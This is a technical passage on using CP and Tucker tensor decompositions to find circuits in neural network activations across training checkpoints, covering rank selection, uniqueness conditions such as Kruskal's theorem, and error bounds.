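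Unlike with PCA, the analyst cannot fit a CP model with many components and keep the first few, but has to refit it from scratch for every $R$. For example, the best one-component fit to the toy tensor (uncentred) has neuron factor $(1, 1.5, 0.5)$, checkpoint factor $(0, 1, 1.64)$ and condition factor $(1.5, 1, 0.5, 0)$, up to scale. This fit blends the two true components instead of recovering either one. It gives neuron 3 an activation of 0.38 at checkpoint 2 under the first condition, where the toy network outputs 0.

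The simplest guide to choosing $R$ is an error plot, which shows the share of the squared activity that the model misses at each $R$. In the toy case, this share falls from 100% with no components to 16% with one and 0% with two. In real data, the curve usually has a bend at best, and the error of the best fit never rises as $R$ grows. Plotting every random start, not only the best, is useful because a wide scatter at one value of $R$ means that ALS often gets stuck there.

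A CP model can be useful even if its error is high. The four components in *Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony* were useful although they left about half the variance unexplained. Similarly, a model of a neural network can describe one circuit well while missing half the activity, and a model that misses only 5% can leave out a circuit that uses few neurons.

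The next check, the similarity plot, shows whether different random starts give the same components. To compare two fits, the analyst pairs up their components, multiplies the cosines between the paired factors over the three modes, and averages the products over the pairs. A score of 1 means the fits agree completely up to scale. *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases*, a study of rats, used the largest $R$ with an average similarity above 90%. This rule is strict, since three cosines of 0.9 multiply to only 0.73. It gave one or two components for nearly all recording sessions, and the final analysis used one for every session.

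Similarity between fits falls when $R$ is too large because a spare component can be used in many ways. With $R=3$, a fit to the toy tensor may split component 1 into one part for checkpoint 2 and another for checkpoint 3, which is easily mistaken for one circuit replacing another. A fit from a different start may instead give two scaled copies of component 1, both active at checkpoints 2 and 3. Both fits are exact, but they imply different changes between checkpoints.

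The plot does not show when $R$ is too small. The blended one-component fit is the best fit with one component, so good starts will keep finding it and its similarity will be high. Checkpoint factors also score high even when the components differ, because most growth curves look alike. For example, if two different circuits switch on at checkpoints 8 and 10 of 20 and stay on, their checkpoint factors have a cosine of 0.92. It is therefore better to look at the cosines for each mode separately and to rely mostly on the neuron and condition factors.

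**Held-out entries.** A third approach is to hide some of the tensor's entries, fit the model to the rest and measure the error on the hidden ones. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, which studied decisions in premotor cortex, removed a random 25% of the data. The regressions in ALS then use only the remaining entries. If extra components are fitting noise, the error on the hidden entries should stop falling or start to rise.

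Holding out random entries is a poor way to choose the number of components when activations change smoothly over training. If the entry for neuron 12, checkpoint 11 and prompt 30 is held out, the entries for the same neuron and prompt at checkpoints 10 and 12 are probably still in the data, with almost the same values. An extra component that only fits how a few neurons respond to the wording of a few prompts will therefore predict the missing entry well, because the same response appears at the neighbouring checkpoints. The held-out error then keeps falling as components are added, long after the new ones have stopped describing anything general.

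Entries should be hidden in runs of neighbouring checkpoints, because a hidden entry is easy to predict when the checkpoints next to it are in the training data. With 20 checkpoints, one can hide a random run of five for each pair of neuron and condition and score only the middle three, so that no scored entry has an immediate neighbour in the training data. This hides 25% of the tensor, but every slice keeps most of its entries because different pairs lose different runs. If activations change more slowly across checkpoints, the runs need to be longer. Nearly identical prompts cause the same problem in the condition mode, so the four versions of a noun pair, for example, should be hidden together.

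Hiding entire checkpoint slices takes an extra step, because CP ignores the order of the checkpoints and so cannot estimate the strengths $a_{tr}$ at a checkpoint with no data. One can fit $W$ and $B$ without checkpoints 9 to 12, estimate the $R$ strengths at each of those checkpoints from half of the neurons, and predict the other half. This tests whether patterns found in the rest of training still hold at the hidden checkpoints. The predictions will fail for a circuit that exists only at those checkpoints.

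Even well-designed held-out tests may indicate the number of components less clearly for artificial networks than for brains. In brain recordings, extra components eventually fit only trial-to-trial noise. A trained network has no such noise, so a small, odd response to one prompt is a real property of the network, and the held-out error may flatten without rising.

In practice, neuroscientists combine these guides and choose few components. The cerebellar study that used non-negative factors chose $R=4$, where solutions were most stable and the fit was good. *Dynamic overrepresentation of accumbal cues in food- and opioid-seeking rats* also used four, and the resulting groups of neurons resembled those from k-means clustering, a much simpler method. For a network in training, it is sensible to report results for several values of $R$ and to trust the components whose neurons and conditions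 stay the same.

### A recurrent network during training

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales*, Williams, Kim and colleagues (2018) ran the main direct test of CP on an artificial network while it learned. They trained a recurrent network of 50 tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. On every trial, the network received a noisy input for 40 time steps and had to decide whether the underlying signal was positive or negative. The data covered 750 training trials.

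The resulting tensor has modes for neuron (50), time step within the trial (40), and trial (750), so it holds $50\times40\times750=1.5$ million numbers. A single component, which has $50+40+750=840$ numbers, was enough to describe it. The component's trial factor took opposite signs on positive and negative trials, and the gap widened as the network learned.

Williams and colleagues then compared the component with the network's weights and found that its neuron factor closely matched the leading eigenvector of the learned recurrent weight matrix. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the leading one has the largest stretching factor, or eigenvalue. They had fitted CP only to the activations, so the method did not guarantee this match.

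A simplified version of the network shows why the two should match. For small values, $\tanh(z)\approx z$, so the activity vector $h_s$ at time step $s$ follows approximately

$$h_{s+1}\approx Jh_s+u\,i_s ,$$

where $J$ holds the recurrent weights, $i_s$ is the input and $u$ holds the input weights. Activity is multiplied by $J$ at every step. If one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the rest are much smaller, activity along the leading eigenvector persists while everything else dies away. New inputs keep adding to what is already there, so the position along that one direction becomes a running total of the input. The sign of the total is the answer to the task. In this network, then, the component seems to correspond to the mechanism that solves the problem, which is more than a good fit could have shown.

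The experiment is still a very easy case. The correct answer depends on one number, the input enters through one set of weights, and there are only two kinds of trial. A network trained on this task is unlikely to develop several circuits at once, so the result does not show that CP can separate circuits that form together, as we would want it to in a language model.

The trial mode also mixes learning with condition, because each trial had its own input and took place at its own point in training. If learning only scales the responses, the trial factor's value on trial $k$ is a product,

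$$(\text{strength at that point in training})\times(\text{response to that trial's input}),$$

and the fit does not separate the two. When the responses are roughly $+1$ and $-1$, one can recover the strength by ignoring the sign. With 64 prompts that produce 64 unknown responses, a low value could mean an early trial or a prompt that the circuit ignores. Running the same inputs through every checkpoint avoids this. For a recurrent network, the tensor then has the same four modes as in MM-PHATE, and CP needs one more factor per component.

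### Learning in mice and monkeys

Williams and colleagues also applied CP to brain recordings from animals that were learning. One dataset contained the activity of 282 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of a mouse navigating a maze over many trials. They fitted 15 components, and several of the trial factors varied with the mouse's starting position, its final position or whether it received a reward, although the model was fitted without those labels. In the second dataset, a monkey moved a cursor on a screen through a brain–machine interface driven by activity in its motor cortex. Three components described how the activity changed as the monkey adapted to a disturbance of the cursor.

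These results are stronger evidence than the recurrent network results that CP can find several meaningful components in messy data, but they are weaker evidence about mechanism. Nobody could compare the neuron factors with the animals' synaptic weights, and a trial factor that drifts over a session may reflect tiredness or motivation as well as learning. An artificial network avoids both problems because its weights are known and only training changes its responses to a fixed input.

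Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that a fixed low-dimensional subspace can miss slowly evolving structure in brain activity, and they propose a more flexible decomposition.

### Later uses on artificial networks

Few researchers seem to have applied CP to other networks during training since the recurrent-network experiment. *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues, 2025) is one example, which came from an open project where anyone could contribute code and analyses. The networks learned to locate a sound from the small difference in phase between the signals at the two ears. Their hidden units communicate in brief spikes, as biological neurons do.

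For the CP analysis, the project recorded the spikes of 30 hidden units, smoothed them over time and fitted non-negative components with modes for neuron, time and trial. As a first pass, it fitted only one component to trials from training. This component was made up of a subset of the units. It was more active when the phase difference was positive, and it rose and fell within each trial roughly like a sine wave. The input was a pure tone, so that rhythm probably comes from the stimulus. The write-up does not describe any change in the component's strength over training, which is the quantity of most interest here.

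In a second fit, to a fully trained network, each of the six components depended strongly on the phase difference. Component 4 was active for negative differences and almost silent for positive ones, while component 5 showed the reverse. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that some hidden units respond selectively to particular phase differences. This conclusion calls for some caution because, in a separate analysis of a version with eight hidden units from the same project, each unit fired at a high rate for most phase differences and dipped around one it "least preferred". Non-negative CP cannot represent a dip directly, so if the 30-unit network worked in the same way, a component that seems to show a preference for positive differences could come from units that fall silent for negative ones.

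Tarasov and colleagues found interpretability to be one of the least developed uses of tensor methods for language models. They discuss three substantial projects. One analyses a layer's weights, another extends sparse autoencoders with products of features, and the third rewrites a whole transformer as one large tensor. None of them decomposes activations across checkpoints.

Researchers who study training often compare checkpoints in pairs with a similarity score, such as SVCCA or CKA, both listed in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* These scores can be too coarse. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved 101 checkpoints of a small two-layer language model and found that existing measures separated only the earliest ones from the rest. Their own score, which they compute from the weights, showed distinct stages with sharp transitions. But even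 a sensitive score gives only one number per pair of checkpoints, whereas CP factors would identify the neurons and inputs behind a change. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (2023) uses an approach closer to CP. It stacks the weight matrices of a recurrent network over the course of learning and looks for low-rank structure in the stack.

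## Checking whether the CP factors are unique

Before reading a component as a group of neurons, an analyst needs to know whether a different set of components would fit the tensor equally well. A CP decomposition is essentially unique if every other decomposition with the same number of components differs only in the order of the components and the scaling of the factors within each. The toy tensor's decomposition is unique in this sense because component 1 appears one checkpoint before component 2. Joseph Kruskal published a general condition for uniqueness in 1977.

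### Kruskal's theorem

The condition uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest $k$ for which every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only one independent set of $k$ columns. A matrix with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ has rank 2 and k-rank 2, because any two of its columns are independent. If the third column is $(2,0)$ instead, the rank is still 2 but the k-rank drops to 1, because $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are proportional.

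Kruskal proved that a CP decomposition with $R$ components is essentially unique if

$$k_W+k_A+k_B\;\ge\;2R+2,$$

where $k_W$, $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the k-ranks of the neuron, checkpoint and condition factor matrices. In the toy tensor each matrix has two independent columns, so the sum is $2+2+2=6$, exactly the $2\times2+2$ required. With two components the sum can never exceed 6, so there is no slack in any mode.

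Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness, and with two or three components it is also necessary, but with more components a decomposition that fails it may still be unique. *On the uniqueness of the canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) reviews the known results. Suppose that ten components have independent neuron factors, but that one responds to $s$, another to $u$ and a third to the sum of the two. These three condition factors are dependent, so $k_B=2$, and Kruskal's condition requires all ten checkpoint factors to be independent ($k_A=10$). If the condition matrix still has rank 9, a later result by Alwin Stegeman guarantees uniqueness as long as every three checkpoint factors are independent.

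When there are at least two components, the CP factors can be unique only if every factor matrix has a k-rank of at least 2, which means that no two components have proportional factors in any mode.

### Two checkpoints and their eigenvectors

The simplest case has a short proof that also shows what the checkpoints contribute. Take two checkpoints $p$ and $q$. Assume that the neuron factors are linearly independent, that the condition factors are too, and that every component is active at checkpoint $q$. The slices are

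$$X_p=W D_p B^T,\qquad X_q=W D_q B^T,$$

where the diagonal matrices $D_p$ and $D_q$ hold the components' strengths. Let a superscript $+$ mark the pseudoinverse, which does the job of an inverse for a matrix that is not square. Because $W$ and $B$ have independent columns, $X_q^+=(B^T)^+D_q^{-1}W^+$. Multiplying by $X_p$ makes the condition factors cancel:

$$X_pX_q^+=W D_pD_q^{-1}W^+,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X_pX_q^+\,w_r=\frac{a_{pr}}{a_{qr}}\,w_r .$$

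Each neuron factor $w_r$ is therefore an eigenvector of a matrix computed directly from the data, and its eigenvalue is the ratio of the component's strengths at the two checkpoints. Any other decomposition with $R$ components must produce the same slices, so its neuron factors are also eigenvectors of this matrix. If the ratios all differ, each eigenvalue has only one eigenvector up to scale, so both decompositions have the same neuron factors up to scale. The neuron factors then determine the remaining factors, because the rows of $W^+X_t$ are the condition factors multiplied by their strengths at checkpoint $t$.

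For checkpoints 2 and 3 of the toy tensor, the matrix is

$$X_2X_3^+=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-1\\2&1&-1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying it by $(1,1,0)$ returns $(1,1,0)$, so the eigenvalue is 1, which matches component 1 being equally strong at both checkpoints. Multiplying it by $(0,1,1)$ gives zero, because component 2 is absent at checkpoint 2. With three neurons and only two components, the direction $(1,-1,1)$, which neither component uses, also has eigenvalue 0. Restricting the search for eigenvectors to the plane spanned by the columns of $X_3$, which must contain both neuron factors, excludes this direction. PCA on $X_3$ found the same plane but returned $(1,2,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$, because it used only one checkpoint, which isn't enough to determine the correct directions within the plane.

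If two components have the same ratio, every vector in the plane spanned by their neuron factors is an eigenvector, so the rotation problem returns within that plane.

Harshman credited the earliest uniqueness result of this kind to R. Jennrich. Rhodes (2013) notes in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* that others have rediscovered the idea behind this result many times, and uses the idea to give a short proof of Kruskal's full theorem.

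### How many components can be unique

For factors with no special structure, the k-rank is as large as the matrix allows, which is the smaller of its two dimensions. In the 512 × 20 × 64 tensor, a model with between 64 and 512 components then has k-ranks of $R$, 20 and 64, and Kruskal's condition becomes

$$R+20+64\ge 2R+2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad R\le 82 .$$

Centring over conditions lowers this limit to 81, because condition factors that sum to zero lie in a space of 63 dimensions.

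*A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (Jacobsson, 2025) uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, which requires the factors to be linearly independent in every mode. The checkpoint factors in the example have length 20, so at most 20 of them can be independent, and the condition can only hold for $R\le20$. Models with 21 to 82 components fail this condition but can still be unique.

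The true limit is much higher than either figure. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) proves a bound that allows up to 512 components here. For cubic $I\times I\times I$ tensors, Borsoi and colleagues put the current limit at roughly $I^2/3$. Someone who fits five or ten components is therefore unlikely to lose uniqueness because of their number. Even two checkpoints would be enough for 64 components by Kruskal's count.

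All these counts are generic, meaning that they hold with probability one for factors drawn at random from a continuous distribution. A network in training does not produce its factors that way. Its learning curves tend to have the same shape, and a designed set of prompts gives the condition factors a regular structure, so it is safer to check the fitted factors themselves.

### Components that emerge together

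If two components form at the same time and keep a constant ratio afterwards, their checkpoint factors are proportional and $k_A=1$. Uniqueness then fails, however many neurons and conditions the tensor has. To see this in the toy tensor, let both components have the checkpoint factor $(0,1,1)$. The slices at checkpoints 2 and 3 are now identical, and

$$w_1b_1^T+w_2b_2^T=(w_1+w_2)\,b_1^T+w_2\,(b_2-b_1)^T .$$

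The two sides give different components that fit exactly equally well:

| | Neuron factor | Checkpoint factor | Condition factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True component 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| True component 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Alternative component 1 | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Alternative component 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, −1, 1, 0) |

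In the true pair, neuron 3 does not respond to $s$. In the alternative pair, all three neurons respond to $s$, and the other component contrasts "$u$ without $s$" with "$s$ without $u$". To remove the response to $s$, an analyst would switch off neurons 1 and 2 if using the true pair, but all three if using the alternative.

This case matters most for studies of training, because many researchers want to explain abrupt, simultaneous changes. It can arise in the gap after step 512 in Pythia's public checkpoints. Adding a checkpoint at which one circuit is further along than the other helps, but adding more prompts does not.

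Proportional factors in the other modes also make the decomposition non-unique. For example, a network might develop one group of neurons that responds to $s$ early in training and another that responds to it later. The two components then have the same condition factor, so the tensor does not determine how to divide the neurons between them, even though their timing differs.

A fourth mode can sometimes restore uniqueness. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) gives the general form of Kruskal's condition, in which the k-ranks of a tensor with $\ell$ modes must add up to at least $2R+\ell-1$. Suppose that the researcher records the activations at several token positions, and that the two components depend on position differently. The k-ranks for neuron, checkpoint, condition and position are then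 2, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to the required 7, so the variation across positions makes up for the lack of it across checkpoints. This requires the stronger assumption that each component uses the same neurons in the same proportions at every position, which may not hold for a circuit that moves information between tokens.

*Cramér-Rao-Induced Bounds for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC tensor decomposition* (Tichavský, Phan and Koldovský, 2012) discusses a real four-way example from a study of how bacterial biosensors respond to chemicals. The model has three components. In three of the four modes, two of the components have proportional factors, but the decomposition is still unique because the pair is different in each of those modes.

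### When non-negativity helps

The alternative pair in the table contains a negative number, so non-negative CP rules it out. It also rules out every other alternative in this example, except those that only reorder and rescale the components. Any other pair has neuron factors $WG$ and condition factors given by the rows of $G^{-1}B^T$, for some invertible $2\times2$ matrix $G$. Neurons 1 and 3 each belong to only one component, so their rows in $WG$ are the rows of $G$, up to scale, and $G$ cannot have negative entries. The conditions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each activate only one component, so their columns in $G^{-1}B^T$ are the columns of $G^{-1}$, which cannot have negative entries either. A non-negative matrix with a non-negative inverse can only reorder and rescale the components.

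The argument depends on each component having a neuron and a condition to itself. If neuron 1 also takes part in component 2 at half strength, so that $w_2=(0.5,1,1)$, the ambiguity returns. Replacing $w_2$ with $(0,0.5,1)$ and $b_1$ with $(1.5,1,0.5,0)$, while leaving the other two factors unchanged, gives the same slices and keeps every entry nonnegative. This moves neuron 1's response to $u$ from component 2 to component 1.

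For ReLU units, constraining the factors to be non-negative may well separate circuits that emerge together, provided each circuit has some neurons and prompts of its own. But if a circuit works by suppressing some of its neurons, the constraint can also produce a unique decomposition that is wrong.

### Components that stay unique when others do not

If two components emerge together, the others can still be unique. Rhodes's proof starts from a lemma that covers this case. The lemma again requires independent neuron factors and independent condition factors, and it groups components into families whose checkpoint factors are proportional. A component that is alone in its family is unique. If a family has several members, their shared checkpoint factor and the space spanned by their neuron factors are unique, but the individual neuron factors are not. The same goes for their condition factors.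 Favier and de Almeida (2014), in *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models*, call this partial uniqueness.

If three of ten components emerge together, the analyst can still trust the neuron groups of the other seven. For those three, the analyst can trust only the time they formed, the three-dimensional space their neuron directions span, and their total contribution to the activations. In the toy case, the space is the plane of vectors whose middle entry is the sum of the outer two, and it contains the true factors, the alternative factors and the two PCA directions.

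This suggests reporting such a family as a whole space rather than as separate components. Removing the whole space from the network's activations is a well-defined experiment, but the result of removing one member depends on which of infinitely many equivalent fits the algorithm returned. A family can be recognized in a similarity plot when different random starts give similar checkpoint factors but different neuron and condition factors.

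### Nearly proportional learning curves

In real data, noise alone almost always keeps checkpoint factors from being exactly proportional, so a fitted model will usually pass Kruskal's test even if the underlying circuits emerged together. Measuring how far a small error in the data can move the factors is more useful.

Tichavský and colleagues answer it for two components. Let $c_A$ be the cosine between the checkpoint factors and $c_B$ the cosine between the condition factors. Suppose that every entry of the tensor has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\lVert w\rVert$ be the length of the neuron factor when the component's other two factors have length 1. For small noise, the mean squared angle between the estimated and true neuron factors, in radians, is at least

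$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-c_A^2c_B^2}\left[N-1+\frac{c_A^2}{1-c_A^2}+\frac{c_B^2}{1-c_B^2}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. The cosine between the two neuron factors does not appear, so two circuits that share many neurons are no harder to tell apart for that reason. What matters is how much they differ in timing and in the inputs that activate them.

The term $N-1$ counts the directions in which the estimate can be wrong. Only one of them points towards the other component's neurons, and both fractions in the bracket belong to that direction. An error in that direction is the harmful one because it mixes the two circuits. The same formula, with 1 in place of $N-1$, gives its size.

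In this example, the strengths of two components follow logistic curves over 20 checkpoints, $1/(1+e^{-(t-m)})$, and each rises from 12% to 88% of full strength within four checkpoints. One curve has its midpoint at $m=10$, and the other has a slightly later midpoint. The condition factors have a cosine of 0.5, as in the toy tensor. The last column of the table applies to the 512 × 20 × 64 tensor when the noise, summed over all entries, is as large as the component.

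| Gap between midpoints | Cosine of checkpoint factors | Mixing error, in units of $\sigma/\lVert w\rVert$ | Angle towards the other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 checkpoints | 0.836 | 2.1 | 0.15° |
| 1 checkpoint | 0.992 | 9.4 | 0.7° |
| 0.1 checkpoint | 0.99993 | 95 | 6.7° |

Once the gap is small, the error is inversely proportional to it. The angles are small only because the noise averages out over 655,360 entries. In a trained network, the errors are not independent, because neighbouring checkpoints and similar prompts share much of the structure that the CP model leaves out. If the entries within each block of 100 had the same error, the angles could be up to ten times larger, and the last pair of circuits would be impossible to separate.

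The same bound can help identify extra components. Tichavský and colleagues tested it on fluorescence measurements of five mixtures of three amino acids. When they fitted four components instead of three, the expected angular error in the emission spectrum was less than 0.2° for each real component and about 4° for the extra one. Losing 20% of the entries increased the expected angular error by only 12 to 26%.

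*A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) defines the corresponding quantity for more than two components, the condition number. To first order, the error in the factors is at most the condition number times the error in the tensor. Vannieuwenhoven complains that many analysts stop once the fit is good, although a small error in the fit need not mean a small error in the factors. Tichavský and colleagues likewise say that when factors are nearly dependent, most algorithms reach almost the same fit, but few recover the true components.

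The condition number is the inverse of the smallest non-zero singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every tensor entry with respect to every factor entry. Many fitting algorithms already compute this matrix. For ten components in the example tensor, it has 5,960 columns. Twenty of its singular values are always zero because the factors can be rescaled without changing the tensor, so the condition number is the inverse of the 5,940th largest. *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions* (2018) gives a geometric interpretation of the condition number as the inverse of the distance to the nearest ill-posed decomposition. A decomposition is ill-posed if, for example, two of its components have identical checkpoint factors.

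Bhaskara and colleagues built this idea into Kruskal's theorem. In their version, a set of columns counts as independent only if its smallest singular value is at least $1/\tau$, for a chosen $\tau$. If the resulting robust k-ranks satisfy Kruskal's inequality, any other decomposition that nearly reproduces the tensor, with factors of bounded size, must have nearly the same factors. For two learning curves scaled to length 1, the smallest singular value is $\sqrt{1-c_A}$. This is 0.087 when the midpoints are one checkpoint apart and 0.0086 when they are a tenth of a checkpoint apart. With $\tau=50$ the threshold is 0.02, so the first pair has a robust k-rank of 2 and the second has a robust k-rank of 1.

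These results are also a reason not to fit close to 82 components. *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods via conditioning of random matrices* (2020) considers tensors with $d$ entries in each mode and $3d/2-1$ components, which is close to Kruskal's limit. Almost every such decomposition is exactly unique, but the robust theorem gives a useful error bound for only an exponentially small fraction of them.

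An accurate fit should use all the checkpoints, so the eigenvector argument should not be used as an algorithm for computing the factors. It would be fast, since it needs only two checkpoints or two weighted averages of checkpoints, but *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* (Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2018) proves that every method of this type is numerically unstable for some range of tensors. The condition number of the reduced, two-slice problem can be far larger than that of the original. With many components and random strengths, it exceeds $4R^2$ at least about 5% of the time.

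### Fits that have no best solution

For a matrix, a best approximation of any given rank always exists. CP offers no such guarantee beyond one component. As de Silva and Lim prove in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, the basic counterexample is

$$x_1\otimes x_2\otimes y_3+x_1\otimes y_2\otimes x_3+y_1\otimes x_2\otimes x_3,$$

where $\otimes$ is the outer product and each pair $x_i,y_i$ is linearly independent. This tensor needs three components, but two diverging components can come as close to it as one likes. Measuring the error in some other way than by squares does not help.

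The drifting feature from the discussion of alternating least squares has exactly this form. Its neuron pattern $w$ and condition pattern $b$ are $x_1$ and $x_3$, their drifts $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are $y_1$ and $y_3$, and the checkpoint vectors are elapsed time ($x_2$) and a constant ($y_2$).

We can use the eigenvector argument to see how common the problem is in the smallest case, a tensor with two neurons, two checkpoints and two conditions. If $X_pX_q^{-1}$ has two different real eigenvalues, two components fit the tensor exactly. If the eigenvalues are complex, no exact fit with two real components exists, and de Silva and Lim prove that no best approximate fit exists either. If the tensor's entries are independent normal random numbers, the eigenvalues are complex with probability $1-\pi/4$, or about 21%. In a network, the eigenvalues can be complex when a feature rotates between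 checkpoints, so rotation is a second cause of failure besides simultaneous emergence.

A small disturbance can also turn a tensor with an exact $R$-component decomposition into one that has no best $R$-component fit, so diverging components do not prove that the CP model is badly wrong. De Silva and Lim propose accepting the limit as a "weak solution". If two components diverge and two components cannot reproduce their limit exactly, the limit always has the three-term form above. For training data, the pair can then sensibly be read as one feature that changes, whereas the raw factors would suggest two enormous opposing circuits.

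### What uniqueness leaves open

Unique factors do not show that a model is right. Any one-component model has them, including the one that blended two groups of neurons in the toy tensor. In a dilute solution, the light from a fluorescent compound is the product of its concentration, its absorption at one wavelength and its emission at another, and the light from several compounds adds up, so CP is approximately the physical law. Even so, Vannieuwenhoven quotes the usual caveat that unique factors represent real spectra only if this model is adequate. No comparable law requires a circuit in a neural network to keep fixed proportions as it grows.

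A correct and unique component is not necessarily a mechanism. If a circuit in layer 3 writes a signal to the residual stream, the signal usually persists in later layers. The tensors recorded at layers 4, 5 and 6 may then all contain the same component, with the same learning curve and responses to prompts, and it may be unique in each tensor. Only layer 3 computes the signal, but we cannot tell this from the later layers' activations alone.

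## Tucker decomposition and PCA of training trajectories

A CP component ties one group of neurons to one learning curve and one pattern over conditions. That restriction is what can make CP factors unique, but a network may use the same neurons for different inputs at different points in training. Tucker decomposition allows for this. It describes each mode with its own small set of basis vectors and permits every combination of them:

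$$x_{ntc}\approx\sum_{p=1}^{R_N}\sum_{q=1}^{R_T}\sum_{r=1}^{R_C} g_{pqr}\,w_{np}\,a_{tq}\,b_{cr}.$$

The weights $g_{pqr}$ form the core tensor, which has $R_N\times R_T\times R_C$ entries. Each entry is the strength of one combination of a neuron vector, a checkpoint vector and a condition vector. CP is the special case in which all three modes have $R$ vectors and only the diagonal entries $g_{111}, g_{222},\dots$ are nonzero.

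Written one checkpoint at a time, the model is

$$X_t\approx W H_t B^T,\qquad H_t=\sum_{q} a_{tq}\,G_q ,$$

where $G_q$ is the slice of the core that belongs to checkpoint vector $q$. In CP, $H_t$ is always diagonal. In Tucker it can be any mixture of the slices $G_q$, so a neuron pattern that goes with one condition pattern early in training can go with another one later.

The multilinear rank of a tensor is the smallest triple $(R_N,R_T,R_C)$ for which a Tucker decomposition reproduces the tensor exactly. Tarasov and colleagues note that each number is the rank of the unfolding along that mode, so ordinary linear algebra is enough to find the triple. The toy tensor has multilinear rank $(2,2,2)$. If its two components had emerged together, the rank would have been $(2,1,2)$, with two neuron patterns but only one learning curve.

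### The higher-order SVD

The standard way to compute a Tucker decomposition is the higher-order SVD. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of outer products of orthogonal vectors, ordered by size, and PCA is the SVD of a centred matrix. The higher-order version applies it once per mode. For the 512 × 20 × 64 tensor with ranks $(10,5,10)$, the steps are:

1. Unfold the tensor along each mode. This gives a 512 × 1,280 matrix for neurons, a 20 × 32,768 matrix for checkpoints and a 64 × 10,240 matrix for conditions.
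2. Compute the SVD of each matrix and keep the leading left singular vectors: 10 for neurons, 5 for checkpoints and 10 for conditions. They become the columns of $W$, $A$ and $B$.
3. Project the tensor onto these vectors to get the core, $g_{pqr}=\sum_{n,t,c}x_{ntc}\,w_{np}\,a_{tq}\,b_{cr}$.

The toy tensor, without centring, gives the following vectors.

| Mode | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
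| Neuron | (0.52, 0.81, 0.29) | (0.63, −0.14, −0.77) |
| Checkpoint | (0, 0.49, 0.87) | (0, 0.87, −0.49) |
| Condition | (0.81, 0.52, 0.29, 0) | (−0.14, 0.63, −0.77, 0) |

The two slices of the core are

$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}3.43&0.04\\0.04&1.04\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.08&0.73\\0.73&-0.31\end{pmatrix}.$$

All eight core entries are non-zero in this orthogonal version. If the true factors are the basis vectors instead, only two are non-zero, $g_{111}=g_{222}=1$. Both versions reproduce the tensor exactly, but the orthogonal one is easy to misread because its second checkpoint vector is positive at checkpoint 2 and negative at checkpoint 3, which suggests a reversal that doesn't happen in the toy network.

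Unlike fitting CP, computing the higher-order SVD requires no random starts. An analyst can compute it once, see how quickly the singular values fall in each mode, and discard the trailing vectors without refitting. A best Tucker fit also exists for every choice of ranks, so the components don't diverge. The drifting feature that made two CP components grow without limit, with slices $wb^T+\tau(\delta b^T+w\varepsilon^T)$, has an exact Tucker form with ranks $(2,2,2)$. The neuron vectors are $w$ and $\delta$, the condition vectors are $b$ and $\varepsilon$, the checkpoint vectors are a constant and elapsed time, and the core has three non-zero entries.

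The truncated higher-order SVD doesn't quite give the best fit, but for a three-way tensor its squared error is at most three times the smallest possible. That error is also at most the sum of the variance discarded in the three modes. Keeping 80% of the variance in each mode therefore guarantees only 40% overall, because the three losses of 20% can add up. Guaranteeing 90% overall means discarding at most about 3% per mode. Alternating least squares, starting from the higher-order SVD, can then improve the fit.

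### Why the vectors are not unique

For any invertible matrix $S$,

$$W H_t B^T=(WS)\,(S^{-1}H_t)\,B^T .$$

A Tucker model fits equally well if we replace the neuron vectors $W$ with $WS$, for any invertible matrix $S$, and multiply the core by $S^{-1}$ along the neuron mode. CP usually doesn't allow this, because $S^{-1}H_t$ would no longer be diagonal, as CP requires. The same substitution works for Tucker's checkpoint and condition modes, so with ranks $(10,5,10)$ we can choose $100+25+100=225$ numbers freely without changing the fit.

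The subspace that the vectors span is unique, at least when the fit is exact. For the toy tensor, the neuron subspace is the same plane that PCA found from the last slice. The checkpoint subspace contains all vectors whose first entry is zero. These include the true learning curves $(0,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1)$, but also $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)$. The Tucker decomposition therefore shows that nothing happens at checkpoint 1 and that two different time courses follow, but it cannot show that one component appears at checkpoint 2 and the other at checkpoint 3.

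The particular set of vectors that the higher-order SVD returns is fixed by convention, as in PCA. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that Tucker vectors and core values are not directly interpretable. It is safer to ask questions about the subspaces, such as how many learning curves are needed to describe a layer, whether a trained probe's direction lies inside the neuron subspace, or whether two training runs have the same condition subspace.

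### When Tucker is the better choice

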